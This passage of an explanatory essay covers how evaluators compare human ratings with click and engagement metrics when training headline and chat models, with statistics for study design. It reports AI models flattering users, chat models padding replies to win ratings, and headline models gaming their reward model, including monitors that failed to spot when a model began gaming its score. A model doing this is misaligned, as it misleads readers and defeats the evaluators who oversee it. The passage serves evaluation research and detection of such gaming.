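The other half, however, got a version that the researchers had instructed to treat the user's actions as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable", so its advice wasn't neutral. The researchers had also asked for ambiguous conflicts, so the flattering version may sometimes have been right. The live experiment therefore shows that people rate agreement above condemnation, which is less surprising than a preference for flattery over good advice.

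A second experiment, with 804 people, is a better test of that. Participants imagined themselves in one of four disputes from a Reddit forum, as the person readers had judged to be in the wrong. They then read a reply that either defended them or followed the forum's reasoning. Participants again rated the defence 9% higher for quality. They therefore favoured the reply that most outside readers would probably have thought worse, though the forum's verdict doesn't settle who was at fault.

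People seem less susceptible to flattery when it is aimed at someone else. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025), people compared replies that differed mainly in a single trait and chose the sycophantic version only about half the time. Language models acting as judges chose it about 75% to 85% of the time. One explanation is that the human raters were reading answers to someone else's question. Participants in Kirk and colleagues' PRISM-X study rated their own conversations and gave higher ratings to the more flattering ones. The studies define flattery differently, so the comparison is only suggestive. If it holds, a thumbs-up from the user is the wrong measure for detecting flattery, and a rating from a paid annotator is a better one. OpenAI added the thumbs-up signal before its GPT-4o update of April 2025.

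### Length, lists and the LMArena ranking

*Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) measures what people reward in ordinary chat replies. It uses the 2023 ratings that PRISM-X later built on, in which 1,396 people scored 29,347 replies from 21 models. Each person saw up to four replies to the same prompt, so the comparison holds the request and the rater fixed. The figures below also adjust for the model that wrote the reply, its position on the screen and the other measured features.

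| One standard deviation more of | Change in rating, out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Length | +5.56 |
| Similarity in meaning to the prompt | +3.69 |
| Lists and headings | +1.93 |
| Freedom from defects such as cut-off or repeated text | +1.58 |
| Phrases expressing caution | +0.05 |
| Refusals and "as an AI" disclaimers | −2.14 |

Length had the strongest association with ratings, but it left most of the variation unexplained. A person's highest and lowest ratings in one conversation typically differed by 52 points, and all 12 measured features together raised the share of variation explained only from 19.5% to 25.6%. Preferring longer replies isn't necessarily a mistake, because a longer reply may contain more of what the person needed. Raters perceived longer replies as more factual, but the study didn't check whether they were.

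A preference of this size becomes a problem when a developer trains on it, because a small advantage in each comparison can become a habit, as with "shocking" in Upworthy headlines. *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* (2026), a study of a stock phrasing in research papers, summarises earlier findings that preference training makes replies longer and that much of the measured gain from that training comes from length.

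It also affects public rankings. LMArena, formerly Chatbot Arena, shows visitors two anonymous replies to their prompt and asks which is better. The site turns the votes into a score for each model, using the Bradley-Terry formula. Its style correction adds terms for length and formatting, so that the probability of model $a$ beating model $b$ becomes

$$\sigma\big(\theta_a-\theta_b+\gamma\,(x_a-x_b)\big),$$

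where $\theta$ is a model's strength, $x$ measures the style of its reply and $\gamma$ is how strongly voters respond to that style. If $\gamma$ were 0.3 and one model's replies were always a point higher on $x$, it would win 57% of votes against a model of equal strength. The correction would rank the two equally.

The correction can also remove too much. If longer replies win partly because they are more complete, $\gamma$ includes some of that benefit, and a model that writes thorough answers loses credit for them. Comparing replies from the same model avoids confusing style with a model's general ability. In later turns of the conversations that Chen and colleagues studied, people rated two replies from one model, and the weights estimated from first turns predicted the preferred reply in 54.8% of 17,908 pairs. Surface features therefore sway people modestly, or at least correlate modestly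 with whatever does sway them.

Selective reporting can make a ranking misleading even when every voter is honest and attentive, and a style correction can't fix this. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) reports that LMArena let a few companies, notably Meta, Google and Amazon, test several versions of a model privately and publish only the score of the version they chose. In a simulation, testing ten versions raised the best score by about 100 points. On the usual Elo scale, a 100-point lead means winning 64% of votes. The researchers also entered their own private versions on the live site and found that selective reporting could help even when the versions were identical, because the best of several noisy scores is usually too high.

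Companies can also tune their models to suit the site's visitors. *Peeking Behind Closed Doors* (2025) warns that a model may overfit to the formats and subjects popular there. A high rank is then weaker evidence of how other users would judge the model.

### Labels

People may rate the same text differently depending on where they think it came from. *LLMAdBench* had people compare chatbot answers that contained the same advertisement in different places, with and without a "Sponsored" label. The scores below divide overall preference among four positions, so 0.25 for each would mean no preference.

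| Position of the advertisement | Unlabelled | Labelled |
|---|---|---|
| Before the answer | 0.132 | 0.176 |
| Early in the answer | 0.234 | 0.209 |
| Late in the answer | 0.352 | 0.252 |
| After the answer | 0.281 | 0.364 |

When the advertisement was unlabelled, people preferred it late in the answer, where it blended in, but when it was labelled they preferred it after the answer. A developer who ran the evaluation without labelling the advertisements would choose the wrong position for a product that must disclose its advertising.

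An AI label had less effect in the third experiment by Cheng and colleagues. They told some of the 801 participants that a reply about a dispute came from another person and told the rest that it came from an AI system, although AI had written all the replies. The label made no significant difference to how right people felt or how willing they were to make amends, and it didn't change the effect of flattery on either. People trusted and preferred flattering replies regardless of which source they were told. An AI label is therefore unlikely to protect people from flattering advice.

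This doesn't show how such a label would affect ratings of a story or news headline, where readers may care more about who wrote it. The students in Zhang, Xiang and colleagues' study often preferred answers that looked artificial to them, but nobody had told them who wrote either answer.

### What people say they want

In the advertising benchmark, stated likelihood of clicking followed overall preference more closely than visibility. Annotators said which advertisement they would click if forced to click one. When neither answer was a tie, they chose an advertisement from the version they preferred overall in 75% of cases without labels and 79% with labels.

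*LLMAdBench* then estimates how strongly visibility and overall preference each predict the stated click. Without labels, the weights are 1.24 for visibility and 1.93 for overall preference. If one version has the more visible advertisement but the annotator prefers the other, the odds are about two to one ($e^{1.93-1.24}$) that they say they would click the advertisement in the version they prefer. With labels, the weights are 1.30 and 2.15, and the odds are slightly higher.

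Real clicks could well follow visibility more closely, because people don't click an advertisement they haven't noticed, whereas the annotators had to look for it. The annotators also couldn't answer that they would click neither, although most people don't click most advertisements. They were university students and researchers, and the study recorded no clicks, so the benchmark can't show how large the difference is.

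Asking people about their general priorities has a similar weakness. Chen and colleagues analysed ratings from participants who, before their conversations, had scored how much seven qualities mattered to them, such as being factual, creative or safe. The researchers matched each quality with a measurable feature of the text, such as the number of numerals and capitalised words for factuality. People who gave a quality more importance relative to the others didn't reliably reward its matching feature more. The average difference was 0.09 rating points, with a standard error of 0.08.

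The measured features were often poor substitutes for the qualities they stood for, so it would be too quick to conclude that people don't know what they want. The count of numbers and capitalised words, for example, was almost unrelated to how factual people found a reply. When the researchers instead used other participants' opinions of each model, the average difference rose to 0.93 points. Someone who cared more than most about creativity tended to prefer models that others found creative. Pairing each priority with the wrong quality removed the effect.

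People's stated priorities seem to be informative about their impressions of replies but not about the features that produce those impressions. The survey had no question about length, yet length had the strongest association with participants' ratings. Comments about specific replies were more useful. People who asked for shorter answers in other conversations gave length less weight in their ratings, and those who asked for longer ones gave it more. A developer who wants to know whether replies are too long would do better to ask about length directly.

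Inferring people's reasons from their choices is also unsafe. *Whose Values, Which Contexts, and What Signals?* (2026) used a language model to classify the reasons people gave for their preferences in the same collection of conversations. Even in conversations about values or controversial topics, only 11.4% of comments cited agreement with the person's values. A developer who treated those preferences as choices between sets of values would mostly be training on something else, such as how helpful or well written the replies were.

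### Why compare two flawed measures

These weaknesses do not make clicks a better standard than human judgement. Researchers can measure several of the biases, and some are small. In the advertising benchmark, when the advertisement was unlabelled, showing an answer as Version A multiplied its odds of winning human annotators' overall preference by only about 1.06. For Claude Opus 4.6, the figure was about 0.51, a strong bias towards Version B. Developers can also correct for length in the reward model or the training objective, though they still have to decide how much of the preference for length is a mistake.

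Ratings are also useful because their errors differ from those in clicks. In the earlier notation, a headline's pull on readers is $C=Q+L$, quality plus lure. Let its human rating be

$$H=Q+B,$$

where $B$ is everything other than quality that sways raters. Suppose that $Q$, $L$ and $B$ are independent and normally distributed, each with a standard deviation of 1. Picking the best of ten drafts by clicks alone, or by ratings alone, raises quality by 1.09 points on average. Picking by the average of the two raises it by 1.26, because lure and rater bias partly cancel.

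The benefit shrinks if the same things sway raters and readers. With a correlation of 0.5 between $L$ and $B$, the gain is 1.16 points, and with a perfect correlation it falls back to 1.09. Adding raters who share the readers' weaknesses therefore makes the result more precise but not much better.

The difference between the two measures is $C-H=L-B$, which no longer contains quality. Texts with many clicks and poor ratings are therefore a good place to look for lure, and those with few clicks and high ratings for padding or flattery. Some of these texts will just have noisy scores, and some may be headlines that tell readers enough that they don't need to click.

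Agreement between the two groups is less reassuring when both lack the same information. An invented detail like those in El and Zou's sales pitches raises $L$ and $B$ together, so it can't be detected from their average or their difference. To find it, a person needs the source and, as Wen and colleagues' raters show, enough time to read it.

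## Designing human evaluation that detects metric gaming

People know different things about a headline before opening the article, after reading it, and a week later, so an evaluation that questions them at only one of these points will miss some kinds of metric gaming.

### Before reading, after reading and later

Before reading, raters should see each headline among others, as on a real page, and say which articles they would open. They should also write a sentence on what they expect to learn. Ye and colleagues found that raters' choices are a poor guide to real clicks, but the sentence records what the headline led them to expect. After reading, raters check the article against their sentence and say whether it met their expectations. Each rater should see only one of the two competing headlines for an article before reading it, because the other may reveal information that the first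 leaves out. Afterwards, they can compare both and say which they would rather have seen.

Older studies suggest that opinions before and after reading are related, but not closely. *Disentangling the Effects of Social Signals* (2014) found a correlation of 0.42, in an experiment where people voted on stories, between the appeal of a story's title and the chance that someone who opened the full story voted for it. *Multi-Faceted Ranking of News Articles using Post-Read Actions* (2012) found very low correlations on a news site between articles' click rates and how often readers went on to share them or comment. Both studies compare different stories, whereas a headline test compares wordings for one story, so their exact figures don't apply to headline tests.

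Judging accuracy requires different people, with the article open and enough time to check the headline against it. They split the headline into claims and mark each as supported by the article, missing from it or contradicted by it. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, labellers scored accuracy, coverage, coherence and overall quality on separate 1-to-7 scales. Coverage is worth keeping for headlines because a true headline can still leave out a fact that changes the story.

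The evaluators ask readers a day or a week later whether they are glad they opened the article. A live product can also record quick exits and return visits. *User Modeling with Click Preference and Reading Satisfaction for News Recommendation* estimates satisfaction from reading speed, because disappointed readers may close the page quickly. Readers who found their answer in the first line may also close it quickly, so the evaluators still need to ask.

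Companies can game return visits too. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026), which collects the experience of 26 experts on online experiments, includes an example from one of them. Even if activity on day 7 predicted activity on day 60 in past experiments, a team can raise the day-7 figure by sending a notification every seven days, without making anyone more loyal.

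Evaluators who survey people who clicked on a headline should report the numbers of satisfied and disappointed readers per 10,000 showings. Satisfaction rates among those who clicked aren't comparable between headlines, even with random assignment, because the headline affects who clicks. Suppose two headlines are each shown 10,000 times. The old one gets 100 clicks and satisfies 80 of those readers, while the new one gets 130 clicks and satisfies 95. The satisfaction rate falls from 80% to 73%, but the new headline satisfies 15 more readers and disappoints 15 more.

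The wording of a survey question also matters. Platform staff told Cunningham and colleagues that asking whether a post made the user angry often got different answers from asking whether it would make people angry. They also found it hard to get answers below 4 on a five-point scale, and thought "worth your time" was too low a bar to separate good posts from very good ones. YouTube addressed this with a scale from "not good" to "absolutely outstanding", with four of its five options positive. A small pilot will show whether the answers are spread out enough to be useful.

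### Evaluators kept out of training

A high score on a measure is weak evidence of a model's quality if the measure was used to train the model. OpenAI's thumbs ratings for GPT-4o had this problem, and a more accurate reward model doesn't necessarily solve it. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* describes reward models that reason before they score a text. These beat simpler reward models on validation data, but their advantage shrank, and often reversed, when researchers trained writing models against them.

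An automatic score can also stop tracking human judgement without anyone training on it. Stiennon and colleagues compared ROUGE, an automatic measure of word overlap with a human-written summary, with their labellers' choices. ROUGE agreed with the labellers about 57% of the time on summaries from models that had only imitated human examples, but about 50% of the time, no better than guessing, on summaries from the model trained on human feedback. Evaluators should therefore recheck any automatic score on the trained model's own output.

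Keeping an evaluator out of training also means not using the evaluator's ratings to choose between saved versions, edit a prompt or filter examples, because each of these optimises for the ratings. Developers can avoid this by using separate raters and articles for development and for a single final test. They can also use new ratings to retrain the reward model, but the final test is still necessary. In simulations, *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) found that overoptimisation shrank over successive rounds of retraining but did not disappear.

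Meta's *Adapting the Facebook Reels RecSys AI Model Based on User Feedback* (2026) describes how Meta made a user survey part of its recommendation system. Facebook asks randomly chosen viewers how well a video matches their interests, and weights the answers to correct for people who don't respond. Only 48.3% of the videos that Meta's earlier rules identified as matches were matches according to the survey. Meta trained a model to predict the survey answers and used it in ranking. In a test on over 10 million users, high survey ratings rose by 5.4%, low ones fell by 6.8% and engagement rose by 5.2%.

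This is good evidence that stated interest and engagement can rise together. But because the system is now optimised for high answers to that question, the higher ratings are less informative than ratings from a separate survey would have been. Meta did not report answers to a question about regret, which would have been a better independent check.

### Two comparisons

Evaluators should compare the trained model's headlines with those its starting model and staff writers wrote for the same articles. The comparison with the starting model isolates the effect of training. Without it, a developer could credit click training for fluency the model already had. The comparison with staff headlines shows whether the trained model is good enough to use, since it can beat a poor starting model and still write worse headlines than the staff.

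Stiennon and colleagues had labellers compare each model's summaries with human-written ones. Labellers preferred the summaries of a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained on human feedback 61% of the time, compared with 43% for a model ten times as large that had only imitated human examples. The models trained on feedback also wrote longer summaries. Adjusting for length lowered their win rate by about 5 points, but the largest of them still won about 65% of the time. Reporting results with and without that adjustment lets readers decide how much of the gain to count.

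A publisher should compare the model's headlines with the human headlines it actually ran. The Romanian survey used only clickbait as its human headlines, which made the comparison with informative AI headlines unfair. The publisher should also draw the model's headlines at random from everything the model writes, not from those that editors approved or a ranking system promoted. Cunningham and colleagues warn that items selected for both engagement and quality can't show how the two are related in general, because the selection has already removed items weak on both.

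### A checkpoint sweep

A checkpoint is a copy of a model saved at one stage of training. In a checkpoint sweep, people rate samples from several checkpoints, and the evaluators look for the point where human ratings have stopped rising but predicted engagement is still going up. Training past that point is overoptimisation. Comparing only the first and last checkpoints can miss it, because a model that improved and then declined may end with the same ratings it started with.

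The horizontal axis should show how far the model has moved from its starting point. Training steps are a poor measure of this because they vary in size. Gao and colleagues used the KL divergence from the starting model, which rose steadily during training. Checkpoints at KL divergences of roughly 2, 5, 10 and 20 would cover a wide range without requiring many ratings. Training separate models with different KL penalties, as Stiennon and colleagues did, gives the same kind of curve but takes more compute.

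Evaluators can learn more by plotting the scores of a separate click predictor alongside the training reward and the human ratings. The predictor should be built from different data, as Jiang and colleagues did with a second reward model for Meta's advertisements. If the training reward rises and the separate predictor's scores don't, the writing model is probably exploiting mistakes in its reward model. If both rise while human ratings fall, the writing model is probably producing wording that attracts people and then disappoints them. The separate predictor may share some of the reward model's mistakes, so evaluators need real clicks to tell which has happened.

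Raters should compare every checkpoint with the same opponent, usually the starting model, so that the results form one curve. This works well for finding the peak but is inefficient for comparing two checkpoints near it. If one checkpoint's true win rate against the starting model is 58% and another's is 54%, evaluators need about 2,400 comparisons for each checkpoint to detect the difference reliably. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the better checkpoint would win about 54% of direct comparisons between the two, and evaluators would need only about 1,200 comparisons in total.

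The checkpoint with the highest measured win rate will usually have a lower true win rate. If six checkpoints each have a true win rate of 55% and each is judged in 300 comparisons, the highest measured rate will average nearly 59%. The evaluators should therefore test the chosen checkpoint again on new articles.

Reading outputs in the order they were produced during training also helps. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tested automatic methods for finding when a model began to game its score in six training runs on general instructions and health questions. Monitors that applied a fixed procedure at each step missed the change in three runs, and access to the score made them no more accurate in the others. A detector that chose its own measurements and compared outputs across steps located the change best. A person who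 reads 50 headlines from each checkpoint side by side has the same advantage over someone who sees only one batch.

### Counts that raters can't do by eye

Raters who see one headline at a time can't tell that a model is using a phrase more and more often, as Wang and colleagues' model did with "shocking". Evaluators can detect this by generating 1,000 headlines from each checkpoint for the same articles and counting how often each phrase appears. They should use the same sampling settings for every checkpoint, because those settings also affect how varied the headlines are.

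The first step is to compare how often each word appears in the starting model's headlines and the trained model's. If a word appears in 7 of the starting model's 1,000 headlines and 40 of the trained model's, the difference is statistically significant even after correcting for testing 5,000 different words. Counting words therefore detects the change early, while 96% of headlines still don't contain the word and few raters would object to it.

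Length and vocabulary are just as easy to measure. Vocabulary here means the number of different words in a sample of fixed size, since larger samples contain more different words. To find repeated templates, evaluators can replace names and numbers with placeholders and measure what share of headlines the ten most common patterns cover. Stiennon and colleagues also measured copying, as the share of a summary's word pairs that appeared in the same order in the source.

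Evaluators can use these counts to decide what to ask raters about, but not to judge whether a change is bad, since shorter headlines may be clearer and more question marks may suit the subject. For repetition, a good follow-up is to show raters a whole page of headlines from each model and ask which page they would rather read.

Detecting unsupported claims requires human checkers, and because such claims are rare, they have to read many headlines. To detect a rise from 2% to 4% in the share of headlines with unsupported claims, they would have to read about 1,140 headlines from each model, but a rise from 2% to 10% takes only about 135. A language model can reduce the work by flagging suspicious headlines for people to check, but people should also check a random sample of the unflagged headlines to find out what the language model misses. Even if they find no unsupported claims in 300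 headlines, the true rate could still be about 1%.

### Raters, blinding and agreement

Untrained people from the intended audience are the best judges of attraction, satisfaction and regret, but accuracy checkers need training and clear rules. Stiennon and colleagues wanted labellers to share the researchers' idea of a good summary, because in an earlier project labellers had approved summaries that the researchers thought fairly poor. The researchers wrote detailed instructions, answered questions in a shared chat and monitored agreement. The same training would spoil an audience panel, because its members would learn to answer as the researchers do.

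Raters shouldn't know which text came from which model. *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* (2025) showed people two unlabelled feeds side by side and chose at random which went on the left. Evaluators should do the same with pairs of headlines, and vary the order of articles so that fatigue doesn't always affect the same ones. One question can also influence the answer to the next. In their study of question-and-answer sites, Zhang and colleagues asked raters on one screen which answer looked more human and which they preferred, and acknowledge that this may have primed them. Giving each question to a separate group of raters would avoid the problem.

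Allowing raters to answer "no preference" also helps, because leaving out neutral answers can make a result look more decisive than it was. In *Social Media Feed Elicitation* (2026), people compared a baseline feed with one built from an interview about what they wanted to see. They preferred the interview feed 48% of the time and the baseline 29%, and had no preference 23% of the time. Without the neutral answers, the interview feed's win rate would be 62%.

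Simple agreement rates can mislead, because raters sometimes agree by chance. Cohen's kappa corrects for that:

$$\kappa=\frac{p_o-p_e}{1-p_e},$$

where $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ is the agreement expected by chance. Stiennon and colleagues' labellers agreed with researchers 77% of the time. If both options were equally common, $\kappa$ would be 0.54. That sounds mediocre, but the researchers agreed with one another only 73% of the time. For rare faults the correction is more drastic. When two checkers each mark 95% of headlines as accurate, they will agree on 90.5% by chance, so 91% agreement gives a kappa of only about 0.05.

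When checkers disagree about accuracy, the instructions are usually unclear or the checkers are rushed. Disagreement about preference may only reflect different tastes, and a larger panel will still give a useful average. Even when checkers agree that a text is accurate, they may all have missed the same false claim.

### How many judgements and how many impressions

To test whether people prefer a new headline more than half the time, the number of independent comparisons needed is

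$$n=\frac{\left(1.96\sqrt{p_0(1-p_0)}+0.84\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)}\right)^2}{(p_1-p_0)^2}.$$

Here $p_0$ is 50% and $p_1$ is the true preference rate that the evaluators want to detect. The 1.96 sets the risk of a false alarm at 5%, and the 0.84 sets the chance of detecting a real preference, known as power, at 80%. Detecting a 53% preference takes about 2,200 comparisons, a 56% preference about 540, and a 60% preference about 190.

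Judgements are rarely independent, because one rater judges many headlines and several raters judge the same pair. If each rater makes $m$ judgements and each pair gets $k$, the required number grows by a factor of roughly

$$1+(m-1)\rho_{\text{rater}}+(k-1)\rho_{\text{pair}},$$

where each $\rho$ is the correlation between judgements by the same rater or of the same pair. With 20 judgements per rater, 5 per pair, and correlations of 0.05 and 0.2, the factor is 2.75. The 540 comparisons become about 1,500, which 75 raters could make on 300 pairs. One judgement per pair would cut the total to about 1,060. Model-written headlines cost almost nothing, so it is usually better to add articles than to add raters for the same article, apart from a small overlap to measure agreement.

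Clicks need far larger numbers. According to Jung and An, the median click-through rate of Upworthy headlines, weighted by impressions, was 1.0%. A 6.7% improvement, the size of AdLlama's gain, would raise that to 1.067%. The impressions needed for each version are

$$n=\frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\left[p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)\right]}{(p_2-p_1)^2}\approx 360{,}000.$$

An average Upworthy package got about 3,600 impressions, so this takes about 100 articles, each with both versions of the headline. The number is higher if the new model helps some articles and harms others. Clicks on one article could never establish the gain, however many impressions it received.

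These calculations also show that a finding of "no significant difference" does not rule out harm. If raters truly prefer a new model in 50% of comparisons, showing that the rate is no lower than 47% takes about 1,700 independent comparisons, using a one-sided test at the 5% level. A developer with 200 comparisons could miss a real loss in quality and report that quality had held steady.

### Rules fixed in advance

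Before collecting results, evaluators should write down the main questions, the sample size, how they will treat ties and missing answers, and what they will do for each possible result. Otherwise they can stop when the result looks good, as Upworthy's editors did, or treat whichever question favoured the model as the main one. Four independent tests at the 5% level give about a 19% chance of at least one false positive. Holm's method corrects for this by comparing the smallest p-value with 5% divided by four, the next with 5% divided by three, and so on.

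Jung and An set a good example for a small team. They committed their rules and baselines to a file before the corresponding runs and logged every later change with its date and reason. They used the evaluation set only once per final model. They calculated uncertainty by resampling whole tests instead of single impressions. A rating study can likewise resample whole raters and articles.

### Surveys and holdouts in live feeds

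An acceptable average can hide a loss in one subject. For their audit of Twitter, Milli and colleagues had 806 users each rate about 20 tweets from their own feeds, shown in random order. Half came from the engagement-based ranking and half were the latest from people they followed. Overall, users said they wanted tweets like those from the engagement ranking slightly more than the latest ones, by 0.06 standard deviations, but for political tweets they wanted them less, by 0.18. An evaluation of headlines should therefore report politics, health and other sensitive subjects separately, and include enough articles on each.

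In *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation*, young adults said they preferred high-quality sources, but their engagement showed no such preference. The feeds they put together differed from the engagement-maximising feed even more than random feeds did, so the gap between their engagement and what they said they valued was systematic, not just random. But the pool of posts was small, and results could differ on a real platform.

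Surveys about a whole service are less sensitive than surveys about individual items. Cunningham and colleagues report that changes to ranking usually shift broad attitudes, such as well-being, by less than 0.05 standard deviations over one to six months. Detecting a shift of 0.05 takes about 6,300 people in each group. One platform advised that "a narrow scope works". For headlines, that means asking readers whether any headline misled them this week instead of whether they trust the publisher.

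To measure later effects, companies use a holdout, a randomly chosen group of users who keep the old version after everyone else gets the new one. Most changes don't need a long holdout. A Netflix analysis of 200 tests, cited by Sigerson and colleagues, found that decisions at two weeks matched decisions at two months 95% of the time. The experts largely agreed that complete reversals are rare, and thought publications exaggerate how common they are because they are interesting.

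However, changes to content quality are one of the few areas where the experts did expect reversals, and introducing a headline model is such a change. In three cases where quality changed, the early engagement figures favoured the worse product. When YouTube demoted tabloid-style videos, watch time was down 0.5% after three weeks but was above the holdout group's after three months. Facebook users who got fewer, more relevant notifications spent less time on the site at first but more a year later. When Bing deliberately made some search results worse, users worked harder to find what they wanted, then gradually came back less often.

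Effects on return visits also appear slowly. On social media, a ranking change takes about a month to reach half its final effect on daily users. If the effect approaches its final size exponentially, a two-week test will show little more than a quarter of it.

An ambitious recent field test shows how difficult such studies are. In *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026) used a browser extension to change the Facebook, Reddit and X feeds of 9,386 people for up to six months around the 2024 US election. Across five alternative algorithms, time on X rose by 0.32 minutes a day and time on Facebook fell by 0.37. Hostility between supporters of the two parties fell slightly, but an index of positive experiences on the platforms also fell, so no one of these measures could have replaced the others.

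That study also lost many participants. Of the 17,095 people who installed the extension, 9,386 met the conditions for the final sample, and the last survey received 3,739 responses. Stray and colleagues found no sign that more people dropped out of one group than another, which makes the comparison between groups less likely to be biased, but the people who stayed may not have been typical users.

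### The cost, and raters unlike the audience

Human evaluation of headlines is affordable. At five minutes each, including reading the article, 1,500 judgements take 125 hours, or $2,500 if raters earn $20 an hour. Long articles and thorough accuracy checks cost more, and a sweep repeats much of the work for every checkpoint. Long field tests are far more expensive. Center for Human-Compatible AI's *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (2024) put the cost of recruiting and paying participants at about $50,000 for a four-month test of one ranking algorithm. A small publisher can reasonably skip the field test and keep a holdout group among its own readers, which costs little money but withholds a benefit from that group.

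A more serious objection is that paid raters differ from the audience. They may be younger, read more carefully, or care less about the subject. In Milli and colleagues' study, 53% of participants were aged 18 to 34, compared with 33% of Twitter users in a national survey. If 58% of younger raters but only 46% of older ones preferred a new model's headlines, the overall preference would be 52.4% with the study's age mix and 50.0% with the survey's. The model's apparent advantage would come from the study's larger share of younger raters.

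Weighting can correct for raters' ages, but not for whatever makes people sign up to rate headlines. Recruiting readers through the publisher's own site is better, although those who answer may still be unusual. Unrepresentative raters are most of a problem when judging attraction and taste, and much less of one when judging accuracy, because whether a headline's claim appears in the article doesn't depend on who checks. They are also not a reason to rely on clicks alone, because the people who click are an unusual minority too, about one in a hundred of those who see a headline.

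### An invented model, from training to a decision

The newspaper, headline model and results in this example are invented. A regional newspaper trains a headline model on clicks from its old A/B tests and saves four checkpoints. For each checkpoint, raters from the newspaper's readership make 540 independent comparisons. In each comparison, a rater reads the article and then says whether they would rather have seen the checkpoint's headline or the starting model's. The starting model makes unsupported claims in 2% of its headlines and uses the phrase "what happened next" in 0.5%.

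| KL divergence | Wins predicted by training reward model | Wins predicted by separate click model | Wins with raters | Unsupported claims | "What happened next" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 58% | 57% | 54% | 2% | 1% |
| 5 | 66% | 63% | 56% | 2% | 2% |
| 10 | 73% | 67% | 51% | 4% | 9% |
| 20 | 81% | 67% | 43% | 9% | 24% |

Up to a KL divergence of 5, every measure of appeal improves. From 5 to 10, both click predictions rise while raters' preference falls, so the model has probably learned to write text that attracts readers but then disappoints them. From 10 to 20, only the training reward model still predicts improvement, which suggests the model is exploiting that reward model's mistakes.

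The fall from 56% to 51% could still be due to chance, so raters make 800 direct comparisons between those two checkpoints. The earlier one wins 55% of them, and the newspaper chooses it. The newspaper then runs a final test on new articles with new raters, who make 1,500 judgements, and a live test on 100 articles with 360,000 impressions per version. It has decided in advance to reject the model if unsupported claims exceed 3%, whatever the other results. The final test can come out in four ways.

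| Change in live CTR | Raters who prefer the trained model | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| +6.7% | 56% | Release it, with a holdout group |
| +6.7% | 44% | Do not release it; change the reward |
| −6.7% | 56% | Use it where the headline must inform by itself |
| −6.7% | 44% | Drop it |

Once the model's headlines have won on both clicks and human evaluation, the newspaper shows them to 90% of readers for six months and keeps showing the old ones to the rest. It splits the test by reader rather than by article so that it can compare the two groups' return visits. Its readership is probably too small for a slight fall in loyalty to show up, so it also asks both groups each week whether a headline misled them.

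It would be surprising, after the sweep, to win on clicks but lose with human raters. The new articles might have covered different subjects, so the editors check the results by subject and read what raters wrote about their expectations. If the articles often failed to deliver what raters expected, the newspaper adds a score for kept promises to the reward and trains again. Because that score is now part of training, the next final test needs a new question and new raters.

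When clicks fall but raters prefer the new headlines, readers are probably learning enough from the headlines alone. The newspaper uses the model for phone alerts and its morning email, where readers benefit without clicking, and keeps staff headlines on the home page, which depends on advertising. If satisfied readers per 10,000 showings had risen despite the fall in clicks, the newspaper would have had a reason to use the model on the home page too.

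If both results are losses, the newspaper drops the model. It also stops using the separate click model to choose checkpoints until it finds out why the click model predicted a win. It first checks whether the old A/B tests still resemble what readers see today.

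## When an offline evaluation can stand in for a live test

In the newspaper's worst case, the separate click model predicted a win, but the live test found a loss. Live tests catch such mistakes, but a product can run only a limited number of tests. Developers therefore also use offline evaluations, which score a system's outputs without showing them to users. Developers usually justify an evaluation by showing that its judge agrees with people about individual outputs.

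Schultzberg (2026), of the music service Spotify, argues in *When Can You Ship on Evals Alone?* that a judge's agreement with people does not tell a team which changes it can release without a live test. A judge that is usually right about single outputs can still give a worse version the higher score, and users may not care about a real improvement in what the judge measures. *The Lifecycle of LLM-as-a-Judge for Large-Scale Recommendation Explanations* (2026) treats agreement with people as necessary but not sufficient, so it also tests its model-written explanations on tens of millions of members of a streaming service for five weeks. Sessions in which members found something to play rose by 0.3%.

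### Four levels of validity

Schultzberg distinguishes four claims that a team might make about an evaluation.

| Level | Claim | Usual evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Output | The judge can tell a good text from a bad one | Judge and people agree on single texts |
| Cross-system | The evaluation ranks different models correctly | Benchmark rankings match people's preferences |
| Unit | A change affects users only through the measured score | Score and behaviour recorded for the same users |
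| Trial | Changes that raise the score tend to improve the live result | Many past changes, each with an offline and a live result |

Whether an offline evaluation can support a release decision depends on how well effects on the evaluation predict effects on live users, across many changes of the same kind. Schultzberg calls this trial-level surrogacy. The term comes from medicine, where a surrogate is a quick measurement, such as a blood test, that stands in for a slow outcome, such as survival. A blood marker can correlate with survival across patients even though drugs that improve the marker don't help anyone live longer. In product testing, each change corresponds to one clinical trial.

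Schultzberg proves that a measure can fully explain a change's effect at the unit level, within each experiment, and still have no predictive value at the trial level, across experiments. Suppose every change to a support assistant makes its replies more detailed, but some changes add details that customers need and others add details that confuse them. Within each experiment, the added detail could explain the whole effect on customers. Yet the team could not use the amount of added detail to predict whether the next change will help or harm. Offline evaluations rarely allow a check at the unit level, because they score texts while live tests record what people do.

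### A strong relation that looks weak

To measure trial-level surrogacy, a team needs a record of past changes with both results for each. Both results are noisy, which makes the relation look weaker than it is. If $R^2$ is the squared correlation between the true effects, the squared correlation between the measured effects tends towards

$$\kappa_S\,\kappa_Y\,R^2,\qquad \kappa=\frac{\text{variance of true effects}}{\text{variance of true effects}+\text{variance of noise}},$$

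where $\kappa_S$ is the reliability of the evaluation results and $\kappa_Y$ that of the live results.

Schultzberg's example is a support assistant whose live outcome is the share of problems it resolves. Across changes, the true effects on the evaluation have a standard deviation of 2 percentage points, and the team measures each with a standard error of 1. True variation therefore makes up $\kappa_S = 4/(4+1) = 0.8$ of the variance in the measured effects. The true live effects have a standard deviation of 0.3 points, and the team measures each with a standard error of 0.3, so $\kappa_Y = 0.09/(0.09+0.09) = 0.5$. If the squared correlation between the true effects is 0.6, the measured effects show only $0.8\times0.5\times0.6=0.24$, and a team could wrongly conclude that its evaluation is nearly useless.

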